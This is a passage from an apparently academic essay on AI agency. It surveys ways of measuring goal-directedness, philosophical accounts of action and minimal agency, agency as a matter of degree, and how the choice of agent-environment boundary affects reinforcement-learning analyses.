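In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The comparison strongly favoured the agent explanation if it allowed for changes of goal, and strongly favoured the alternative if it didn't. The wall-follower's result also depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues mention that one might say it "wants to avoid walls", but only the four balloons were on the list. They accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions, and their paper is subtitled *A Relative Definition of Agency*.

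### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a choice between two explanations. Their maximum-entropy measure is based on how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by guessing at random. A goal alone doesn't give a prediction, because the system might pursue it well or badly. So for every level of success they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids adding any other assumptions. For a single decision d in situation s, this policy has the form

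π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. With n possible decisions, the score is

max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where the average is over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives a move towards the cheese probability 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

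A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because β can be negative. We can tell from the score that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse wants it. This is the same ambiguity between R and −R. MacDermott and colleagues suggest we could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. This is a normative assumption, and it is reasonable for mice.

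They tested the measure on a simulated grid where an agent had to walk past a cliff to a goal while wind sometimes pushed it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. They also widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score fell from 37.8 at one square to 16.8 at three, then rose slightly to 18.9 at four. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were its only goal.

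The search has to be limited because, if utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. We can always pick a utility function that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes, as the reward R did in the thermostat example. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing variables that leave out the actions, so the score depends on which variables they choose. A low score may only mean that nobody considered the right variable.

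### Lucky objects

An object can also score well by accident. Suppose a stone happens to block a pipe, and stones come in 100 sizes, only one of which fits. If we treat the stone's size as its decision and a blocked pipe as its goal, the stone scores log 100 = 4.6, far more than the perfect mouse. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a high score as evidence that success wasn't an accident, and it might be for a stone we picked up at random. But somebody who searches a riverbed for a stone that fits will eventually find one, and that stone will get the same score.

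Orseau and colleagues' test should do better here, because "its size never changes" is a very short mechanical description that predicts the stone perfectly. Under the causal test described earlier, widening the pipe excludes the stone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure to behaviour after such changes might separate true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this for later work.

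### Ability and effort

A low score may also come from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings. The model's measuring skill is estimated from a separate task, in which it has to find the height of one block. Suppose random choices give an average tower height of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should give 17 cm, and the model achieves 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

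They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. The method covers only the goal in the prompt, though, and a model whose training favoured short answers might take fewer measurements because it was pursuing brevity instead.

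*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from inside the system. It tested an agent's abilities, changed its surroundings, and trained probes to read goal-related information from its internal activity before and after it reasoned. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals. Such probes could help with cases like Alice's, although finding information about a goal inside a system doesn't prove the system wants to achieve it.

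Critics doubt that there is anything objective to measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that attributing goals because they help with prediction, as Dennett does, gives up on objective measurement, and that if we look for intentional behaviour we will always find some. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and studies these interpretations mathematically. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a different objection to purely behavioural tests, which is that circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could.

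I think the first criticism is right about the general case but proves less than it seems to. Orseau and colleagues' odds depend on their list of goals, but once the list is fixed, anyone can check the odds, and wanting the triangle that ran in circles to be an agent doesn't make it one.

### What a goal buys and what it costs

A goal lets us work out what an agent will do in situations we haven't seen. Psychologists use this to test whether a rat has a goal or just a habit. They move the water in its maze, much as we move the mouse's cheese in the causal test, and if the rat stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence of a goal. A complete agent function would also include the rat's response, but we would have to know that response already to write the function down.

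Goals also combine in a way that policies don't. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that can collect a large cheese and a small blue one, or the large cheese and a small pink one. The best routes curve in different directions, so averaging them might send the rat straight to the large cheese, past both of the small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three. We also need a goal to call anything a mistake. The thermostat beside the lamp follows its rule perfectly, and the result is a failure only because the designer wanted a warm room.

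The drawback is that two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about its goal. To settle this, they need assumptions about rationality, a list of possible goals, or a way to interpret the system's internals. If they also insist on writing the goal as a reward, they exclude the judge and the courier robot.

Whether to treat a goal as part of the agent depends on the machinery. When a program reads a target from memory and plans towards it, an engineer can find the target, change it and see the behaviour change to match, so the goal is as much a part of the agent as its memory is. If nobody can locate a target in a trained network, it is safer to treat the goal as a hypothesis about the agent and to state the assumptions behind it.

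## What do philosophers require of an agent?

Even a system with a target stored in its memory may not act in the sense that interests philosophers. They distinguish what you do, such as kicking a ball, from what merely happens to you, such as your leg kicking when a doctor taps your knee.

In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong complains that AI researchers skip this distinction. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook defines AI as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions, but according to Wong, they never argue that artificial systems can act. Wong finds this odd because the same researchers are much more careful about whether machines think or understand. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that such definitions rely on words like "perceiving" and "acting", which are as hard to define as "agent".

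A textbook writer could reply that they are only defining how the book will use a word, which needs no argument. That is fair, but then nothing follows about agents in the ordinary sense. If "agent" means anything that maps percepts to actions, calling a chess program an agent is no evidence that it has reasons for its moves.

Wong separates two easily confused questions: whether a particular piece of behaviour is an action, and whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first because their examples are healthy adults, whose ability to act nobody doubts. We can't take that ability for granted in a thermostat or a chess program.

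### Actions and their causes

Suppose you come home at night and flick a switch. You turn on the light, and you also alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You meant to turn on the light but not to alert the burglar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If you flick a switch intentionally and alert a burglar without meaning to, these are one event under two descriptions, so alerting the burglar is also something you did. Other philosophers count two actions, one of which generates the other, but they agree that the unintentional action depends on the intentional one. On the standard conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally.

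Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Your reason for flicking the switch was that you wanted to see and believed that flicking it would light the room. The standard theory adds that this desire and belief caused your finger to move, and caused it in the right way. Many philosophers now include intentions as a separate kind of cause, because an intention can organise a plan over months and a passing desire can't. You can accept the standard conception without the standard theory. Some philosophers hold that we explain an action by identifying its goal, without naming any cause, though most reject this.

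An agent function would record that your finger moved after you came into a dark room, and that entry would be the same if the movement had been a spasm. Other entries might differ, however. If you had heard that the bulb was broken, you would have left the light switch alone, but the spasm would have happened anyway.

Whether an agent function can show that a system has beliefs and desires depends on what beliefs and desires are. Dennett thinks we may attribute them to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour, so for him a complete agent function contains all the evidence we need. But most defenders of the standard theory think that a system has beliefs only if it has internal states of the right kind, with the right content. If they are right, we have to look at the decision machinery. Davidson was stricter still and thought that only creatures with language have beliefs.

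### The right cause by the wrong route

Davidson himself found a serious problem for the standard theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, so he forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hands slip and the rope runs out. His intention caused exactly the movement he intended, but he didn't let go of the rope.

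In a related case from Roderick Chisholm, a nephew drives off to kill his uncle and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew does act, since he is driving the car. But he doesn't kill his uncle intentionally, even though his plan to do so led to the death.

Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general what the right kind of causation is, and concluded that the theory gives only necessary conditions for action. Others have proposed repairs, and a natural one is to require that the intention keep guiding the movement while it happens, which rules out the climber's slip.

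The same thing can happen in a machine. Suppose a warehouse robot calculates that it should put down a crate, and the calculation uses so much power that the gripper loses current and opens. The plan was to release the crate, and the plan caused the release, but the gripper never received a command. An engineer can tell this fault from a normal release by checking the design, because a power cut is not one of the steps by which a machine, as Russell and Subramanian define it, runs its program.

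Including the machinery therefore helps, because the definition then covers how an output came about. But the definition relies on a designer to say which route is normal. Nobody designed the climber, so we still need to know what makes some routes normal in him. Wong raises a similar doubt about machines. We can distinguish an output that a system learned to produce from one caused by a faulty circuit, but this doesn't show that the system is active in any substantial sense when the circuit works.

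### The disappearing agent

Some philosophers think these cases point to a deeper fault in the standard theory. On that theory, your desires and beliefs cause your movements. This is one event leading to another, and it is hard to see where you do anything. This objection is called the problem of the disappearing agent.

David Velleman starts from the fact that people sometimes disown their motives. Someone might criticise a colleague out of a jealousy that she rejects. The jealousy causes the criticism, but Velleman would say that she hasn't fully taken part in it. He proposes that a motive nobody could disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, could play the role of the agent. Michael Bratman looks instead to "self-governing policies". Here a policy is a standing commitment about which desires to treat as reasons, such as a commitment never to act from jealousy. Bratman thinks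 these commitments can represent the person's own point of view because people keep them for years.

Alfred Mele replies that the agent is the human being, and that no desire could be the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide as agents do. In his view, the jealous critic took part in her action, but in a defective way, so we should call her a shrinking agent rather than a disappearing one.

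Other philosophers respond by abandoning the standard theory and holding that the agent causes the action directly, in a way we can't break down into events inside the agent. Critics answer that this explains very little. You existed all day, so your existence can't explain why you flicked the switch at nine o'clock and not at eight.

Defining an agent as a policy and its machinery is open to the same objection. In Sutton's model, for example, events in one component cause events in the next, and none of the four components is the agent.

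We could adapt Mele's reply and say that the agent is the whole robot, but that assumes the robot acts, which is what we wanted to find out. Mele didn't face this problem because he could take it for granted that human beings act. Velleman's strategy does no better. The learning rule might seem to be the part that a robot can't disown, since it revises the other parts, but it isn't the part that carries crates.

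It is more promising to ask what makes the parts work as a whole. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that an AI agent needs capacities directed at consistency and unity of purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. For example, a robot might have one controller that drives it to the charger when the battery runs low and another that drives it back to the shelves when there are orders to fill. With a low battery and many orders, it might shuffle back and forth in the corridor until it stops. Each controller would be pursuing a goal, but the robot as a whole would not. If we added a process that compared the two goals and chose charging, it would make more sense to say that the robot is going to the charger. This distinguishes a robot that does something from a collection of parts that do, though it doesn't answer someone who thinks that no series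 of events could be an action.

### Actions without intentions

The standard theory looks too demanding to cover simple animals. A spider crossing the floor seems to be doing something, whether or not it has beliefs. One response is to treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency only, and to look for weaker conditions for minimal agency.

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that an action is a movement under the agent's guidance. A spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them with strings. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. If a car coasting downhill is going where the driver wants, he may never touch the wheel, but he is still guiding the car because he would steer if it drifted.

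An agent function can express the driver's guidance because it includes what he would do if the car drifted. It is less able to distinguish that guidance from the control of his pupils. They widen in the dark and narrow in the light, which is useful and well regulated, but a mechanism in his eyes guides them rather than the driver himself. Physiologists similarly distinguish, as Wong explains, flexible behaviour of the whole organism, which is under central control, from reflexes that the peripheral nervous system controls. The philosopher Tyler Burge extends the idea to single-celled organisms, some of which coordinate their whole bodies. A mapping from inputs to outputs doesn't show whether the control is central or local.

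On Dretske's account, a system acts because of what it has learned. Dennett asked why the link between a situation and a response has to come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin mentions the simple answer that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own because it just lists cases we would like to exclude.

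In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent has to control what it does, so the mechanism behind its actions has to belong to it, and that a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. Räz's example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and the program has to make the same move to block it. At first the program has no information about which move each arrow signals. It has a network of links from arrows to moves, and a learning rule that strengthens the links that lead to successful blocks. The designers chose the network and the rule, but the program acquired its responses to the arrows by playing. Räz considers this a rudimentary form of control.

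A copy built with the right links would make the same moves without having acquired them, like the network trained to imitate DQN. A mapping over whole histories can show that a system's behaviour depends on its past experience, as long as the system is still learning. Räz considers this dependence necessary for learning but not enough for control.

How much the program gained by learning is debatable. Its designers picked the rule and the rewards, so anyone who knew the attacker's code could have predicted which links would become strong. But parents can sometimes predict what a child will learn, and we don't usually conclude from this that the child lacks control.

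### An agent that makes itself

Barandiaran and colleagues set conditions for agency that most machines don't meet. An agent must define itself as an individual, be the active source of what it does, and regulate this activity by a norm of its own. They use five cases to show how a system can meet some of these conditions without the others.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
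|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in substances by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the case of the kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's own needs, but the mother provides it. The tremors come from the person's own body, but they serve no norm. (The table concerns a particular activity, so a person with tremors is still an agent in other things that she does.)

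Being the active source is harder to define than it sounds. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either. Once in the air, someone who dives off a cliff moves almost exactly like someone who falls off it, and gravity dominates both descents. The difference is that the diver brought about the fall by jumping. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations:

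dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent changes p, one or more of the conditions in Q, during some period T. For the diver, p includes whether there is ground underfoot. The environment doesn't normally change these conditions in a comparable way.

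The agent and environment functions in reinforcement learning resemble the first two equations, which is why a slot machine and its player can swap roles. Nothing in them corresponds to the third equation. We also can't tell from the functions whether the system is an individual, because somebody has to choose the agent-environment interface before writing them down. We can check a mapping against any norm we like, but that doesn't show that the norm is the system's own.

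Barandiaran and colleagues derive both individuality and norms from how an organism maintains itself. In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would tend to run down if removed from the network. A bacterium's membrane holds in the reactions that rebuild the membrane, and without food both would stop. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the bacterium itself, whatever anyone else thinks. It is an agent because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain these processes.

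A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low doesn't depend on this activity to keep its circuit boards and wheels intact. If it fails to reach the charger, somebody can plug it in next month and it will work as before, whereas a starved bacterium falls apart.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on this account artificial systems lack even minimal agency. That is true of familiar machines, but the definition doesn't require life. Barandiaran and colleagues say that patterns of brain activity or social habits might also form self-sustaining networks. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends this line of thought from the simplest cells to humans, and argues that we need concepts such as norms, intentions and reasons to understand systems with purposes.

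One can accept everything they say about bacteria and still doubt that an agent must have a stake in its own survival. Someone who gives her life for a cause is clearly acting, even though she isn't trying to survive. They allow for norms that people acquire from their culture, which covers this case, but then it is less clear why a robot couldn't acquire a norm through training.

### Can a planner act for reasons?

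In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that there are several forms of agency. Butlin argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of the environment to search ahead can also act for reasons.

A robot at a junction has learned that the left corridor leads to a charger with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a dead end, and that the right corridor always leads to a loading bay. It currently values reaching the charger at 10, the loading bay at 4 and the dead end at 0. It multiplies each value by its probability and gets 9 for left and 4 for right, so it goes left.

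The argument for calling this an action for a reason has four steps:

1. The robot represents which states are likely to follow each action, and how valuable those states are.
2. Given its goals, the fact that the left corridor probably leads to the charger counts in favour of going left.
3. The robot uses its representation of this fact to choose, so it goes left on the basis of the fact.
4. To act on the basis of a fact that counts in favour of the action is to act for a reason.

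A model-free robot might have learned only the two totals, 9 for left and 4 for right. It would also go left, but it would not represent the charger as the place where the corridor leads. The two robots would behave differently if somebody told them that the charger was broken. The planner could set the charger's value to 0 and turn right immediately. The model-free robot would keep going left until enough trips to the broken charger had lowered its estimate for left.

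In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects to the fourth step. According to Dung, the planner has goal-directed control, which means it chooses actions by their expected outcomes. Parts of a person can have that too. When you reach for a cup, your motor system predicts where your hand will go and corrects its path without your knowing about these calculations. If predicting and evaluating outcomes were enough, movements driven by such calculations would count as done for reasons, even though the reasons weren't yours.

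Dung therefore requires that the reasons belong to the system as a whole. A system meets this requirement if it has beliefs, which are states that it can combine with different goals and revise in light of new evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way.

The objection succeeds against the fourth step as it stands, but a smaller change than requiring reflection may handle the case of the cup. In the robot, the search determines where the whole machine goes, while your motor system only works out how to carry out what you had already decided. We could say that a system acts for a reason when the search that settles what the whole system does uses that reason. This would exclude the motor system but include the planner, along with animals and small children who seem to act for reasons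 without reflecting on them. Davidson didn't require conscious reasoning in adults either. He counted a cook as acting intentionally when she adds spice to a stew to improve the taste without thinking about it, because she would have reasoned that way if she had been aware of her attitudes.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) goes further than Butlin and defends a kind of intentionality in systems that don't search ahead. Psychologists often divide human thought into a fast, automatic kind, called System 1, and a slow, deliberate kind, called System 2. People use both, so we rarely have to ask which of them intent requires. We do have to ask this about a model-free system, since it only looks up an action under its policy. The comparison with people is imperfect, though. Defenders of the standard theory can count an experienced driver's automatic gear changes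 as intentional because they serve a longer-term intention, such as getting to work. A system with only habits would have no such intention.

In the 2022 paper, Butlin holds that a planner isn't an agent if a programmer gave it its model, because it has learned nothing. A chess program that searches millions of positions using hand-written rules and values would then represent facts that favour its moves but not be an agent. So unless something that isn't an agent can act for reasons, Butlin's view implies that searching ahead isn't enough for acting for reasons, and that the system must also have learned.

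### Agency in degrees

Disagreements like these have led some philosophers to stop looking for a single line between agents and non-agents. Dung instead gives each system a profile along five dimensions of agency.

**Goal-directedness** requires at least that a system seek out certain states and maintain them despite disturbances, which a pocket calculator doesn't do. Systems that choose by comparing expected outcomes count as more goal-directed than those that act from habit.

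**Autonomy** is the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting. It is greater in systems that rely more on learning and less on what their designers built in.

**Efficacy** is the ability to affect the world without help. A program that plays video games has only a little, because it affects just a virtual world. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, have less agency in this respect, though they score highly in all other respects.

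**Planning** starts when a system learns that some actions are useful because of what they make possible later, and it increases with how far ahead the system can plan.

**Intentionality** is acting for reasons in Dung's demanding sense, which humans can do and perhaps some intelligent animals.

Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) also describes profiles. It lists seven capacities: representing the environment and the available behaviours, having goals, assigning expected values to behaviours, choosing between them, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this more or less independently. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency, because it only sets off a fixed response. A sponge larva has somewhat more. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the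 reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has a similarly low level of agency.

Chai and Railton call the seven capacities a functional kind because together they let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. Expectations are central to this. When an action the system expected to work fails, the system learns something about the world, so acting is also a way of running experiments. They cite the game-playing program AlphaZero, which became stronger as its developers removed human input and let it learn by playing against itself.

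Dung's dimensions overlap with Chai and Railton's seven capacities, but some systems would rank differently on the two lists. Dung treats efficacy as a separate dimension, so a planner that can only send advice to a human scores lower than one that can move things itself. Chai and Railton don't list efficacy, though they discuss bodies separately.

A third proposal, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), treats agency as a functional kind but ties it to one property, the ability to make counterfactual models of what would happen if one took different actions. The paper calls this property "super-explanatory" and intends the definition to cover natural and artificial agents. This gives a clearer answer than a profile does, but much depends on what counts as making a model. Encoding a model in the sense of Richens and colleagues' proof may not be enough, because the policy might never use it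 to compare possible outcomes.

A profile is more useful for describing what a system can do, and it avoids arguments about borderline cases. But it doesn't set a cutoff. A court deciding whether a company or its software made a purchase would still have to determine which capacities matter and how much of each is enough.

### Three systems compared

The table applies these accounts to an ordinary thermostat, a chess policy and a planner. The chess policy is a network that was trained by reinforcement learning, no longer learns, and picks each move without searching ahead. The planner is a warehouse robot that keeps updating its model of the building from experience and searches that model before it moves. Several verdicts are debatable because the philosophers didn't discuss these exact systems.

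| Account | Thermostat | Frozen chess policy | Planner that learns online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory, if beliefs must be real internal states | No. It has no beliefs or desires. | Doubtful. Its learned responses may not amount to beliefs. | Open. Its model and values might count as beliefs and desires. |
| Frankfurt's guidance | Doubtful. It regulates the temperature much as a pupil regulates light. | Plausible. It adjusts its play to whatever the opponent does. | Plausible. It corrects its route as it goes. |
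| Dretske's learned behaviour | No. Its designers fixed the response. | Yes. Training linked positions to moves. | Yes. Experience shaped its choices. |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No. Its parts don't depend on its activity. | No. Winning does nothing to sustain it. | No. Its parts would last without its activity. |
| Butlin on minimal agency | No. It has learned nothing. | Yes. It learned which moves lead to later rewards. | Yes. It learns what its actions lead to. |
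| Butlin on acting for reasons | No. It has no model. | No. It doesn't search ahead. | Yes. It searches a learned model. |
| Dung | Some efficacy, no planning. | Some planning, little efficacy. | High on most dimensions, doubtful on intentionality. |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | No. It doesn't model outcomes. | Probably not. It picks a move without modelling the alternatives. | Yes. It models what each action would lead to. |
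| Chai and Railton | Very little. It has a fixed set of responses. | Some. It represents the board and chooses, but no longer learns. | Much more. It has all seven capacities to some degree. |

On Dung's account, neither the thermostat nor the chess policy has more agency overall. The thermostat can heat a real room without anyone's help, while the chess policy can give up a piece to win the game later.

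The accounts disagree most about the chess policy. Dretske and Butlin count it as a minimal agent because of how it learned, while the proposal about counterfactual models probably excludes it because of what it does when it chooses a move. An engineer could change the second verdict by adding a search over possible moves, without retraining the network. The two versions might still choose the same move in many positions, so a list of those moves wouldn't show which version had played them.

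## Where does the agent end and the environment begin?

Suppose an engineer adds a search to the frozen chess policy. If she counts the search as part of the agent, the agent receives board positions and sends moves. If she counts it as a tool the agent uses, the agent also sends queries to the search and receives answers. The program plays the same moves either way. The only difference is where she draws the agent-environment interface, which the formal definitions from reinforcement learning take as given.

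### Moving the line

Take the slot machine whose left lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and whose right lever pays 1 with probability 0.4. A player tosses a coin before every pull, then pulls left after heads and right after tails. If we count the coin as part of the player, the policy is random, because it gives each lever a probability of ½. If we count the coin as part of the environment, the player observes heads or tails and the policy involves no chance.

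The value function also changes. The expected reward from the next pull is 0.55 with the coin inside the player, but with the coin outside, it is 0.7 after heads and 0.4 after tails. These average 0.55, so the expected reward before the toss is the same in both cases.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that, in reinforcement learning, moving the boundary does not change the expected reward of a fixed policy, measured from the start, but can change the values of individual states, the optimal policy, and the reward the optimal policy earns.

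The optimal policy can change depending on whether we include the machine's source of randomness in what the player observes. A computerised slot machine decides its payouts with a pseudo-random number generator, whose internal state determines its next output. Usually we assume the player can't see that state, so the best policy is to pull left every time for 0.7 per pull. If we instead assume the player can see it, nothing about the machine is random, and the best policy is to pull whichever lever is about to pay. If the machine draws a separate number for each lever, this policy fails only when neither would pay, so it earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 per pull. No real player could earn that much from the same machine, because the generator's state is hidden from them.

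The boundary between agent and environment causes trouble when one program learns by copying another. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate a search program that tries out moves in a simulator and then resets it by restoring the computer's memory. That memory includes the state of the random number generator, so the search can exploit chance events that the network cannot foresee.

Jiang constructs a game in which such copying is useless. Either button A or button B wins at the end, and playing well early on makes A more likely to win. An expert who can see which button wins always presses it, so has no reason to play well beforehand. The learner can't see which button wins, so it needs to play well early on, which the expert never demonstrates.

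### One estimate, two guarantees

Engineers often shrink a video game's image before passing it to a neural network. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. Jiang uses a very small problem to show that this choice can change what the theory guarantees, even though the learning algorithm does the same thing either way.

A version with a slot machine has one lever and a light that is green or red with equal probability. The lever pays 1 when the light is green and 0 when it is red. The agent's camera image passes through a filter that removes the colour, and the agent estimates the payout at 0.5. A standard guarantee for such an agent is

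expected reward ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

Here, v* is the best possible expected reward, ε is the error from limited data, and ε_approx is the average squared error of the best estimate available to the agent. C measures how thinly the data cover some actions. With one lever, C is 1, and with unlimited data, ε is 0.

If the filter belongs to the environment, the agent faces a machine that pays at random half the time. Its estimate is exactly right, so the guarantee is 0.5. If the filter belongs to the agent, the true payout is always 1 or 0, and the estimate is always off by 0.5. This makes ε_approx 0.25 and lowers the guarantee to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is worthless because the machine never pays less than 0. The agent earns 0.5 in both cases, since there is only one lever to pull.

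Jiang fixes this by stating the assumptions without referring to individual states. The estimate only has to be right on average over the situations the agent's own possible policies would lead to. The estimate of 0.5 meets this condition wherever the filter is, and the new guarantee is 0.5 under both boundaries. The guarantee now compares the agent with the best policy its own estimates could produce, rather than with an ideal player who sees the light.

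However, an agent that minimises squared error may reject an estimate that is right on average. Suppose the lever gives a reward of 0.5 whatever the colour, and the agent has to choose between an estimate of 1 for green and 0 for red, and an estimate of 0.6 for both. The first has the right average, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the second, so the agent will choose the second. Jiang therefore adds a condition that ensures the fitting procedure can find the right estimate. The paper extends the method to fitted Q-iteration, a relative of the algorithm in DQN.

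Jiang doesn't want researchers to give up boundary-dependent analyses, which are often easier to work with. But the guarantees from these analyses apply to an agent together with a particular way of dividing the problem into agent and environment.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the boundary is only one of the choices an observer must make before calling something an agent. It divides Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and claims that whether a system meets each one depends on a reference frame.

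| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being an individual | A boundary | Niels Bohr's person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or not |
| Being the source of its actions | The variables in a causal model | The factory's thermometer, which is a decision in one model and a goal in another |
| Having a goal | A test for which goals are meaningful | A rock, which we could credit with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
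| Adapting | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy, which adapts if any change of output counts but not if only a change of rule does |

The table shows that somebody has to choose the boundary. That doesn't make the choice arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues say it is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Speed isn't a matter of opinion, because anyone can state the frame and convert one figure into the other. There is no such conversion rule for agency yet. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof of their claim, and they call both a natural next step.

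The conclusion is also broader than the four claims behind it, because it covers every measurement of agency. Their claims about goals and boundaries apply to nearly all systems, and their claim about adaptation applies to many, but their claim about the source of action is only that two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers in some cases. A system also has to meet all the conditions at once, so if a rock fails to adapt under every reasonable frame, it is not an agent, whatever goals we assign it. To show that the verdict on a particular system is arbitrary, we would need two complete, equally reasonable frames that give different answers. Such a pair probably exists for the thermostat, which passes the causal test when its designers are included and fails it when they are not, but it is much less clear that one exists for a mouse.

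Facts about a system can also rule out some boundaries. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that exist inside a simulated world such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Suppose we treat a region of cells as the agent's internal state and some other cells as its inputs. The paper proves that if the inputs are exactly the outside cells that can affect the region over a given number of steps, the region behaves like a policy with memory in a partially observable MDP.

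We can check this condition. For a region of one cell, the inputs must be the 8 cells around it if we look one step ahead, and the 24 nearest cells if we look two steps ahead. If we listed only the cells on the left, the boundary would be faulty, and the "agent" would seem to change for no reason. But every finite region has a correct set of inputs, even a patch of blank grid. The rules of the world determine a region's inputs once we have chosen the region, but they don't determine which region to choose.

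"Arbitrary" might just mean that the definition of agency doesn't determine where the boundary goes. That seems right, since the word "agent" doesn't settle whether Bohr's stick is part of the person, though our purposes often do. To predict how a blind man will find a doorway, it helps to include his cane, while a doctor treating him will leave it out. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea of treating something as an agent when this is useful could become a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict and explain. They leave open whether that rule or any other is defensible.

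### Memory outside the agent

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend beyond the body. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes there too. He always carries the notebook, consults it without hesitation, and trusts what he finds in it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked up the address.

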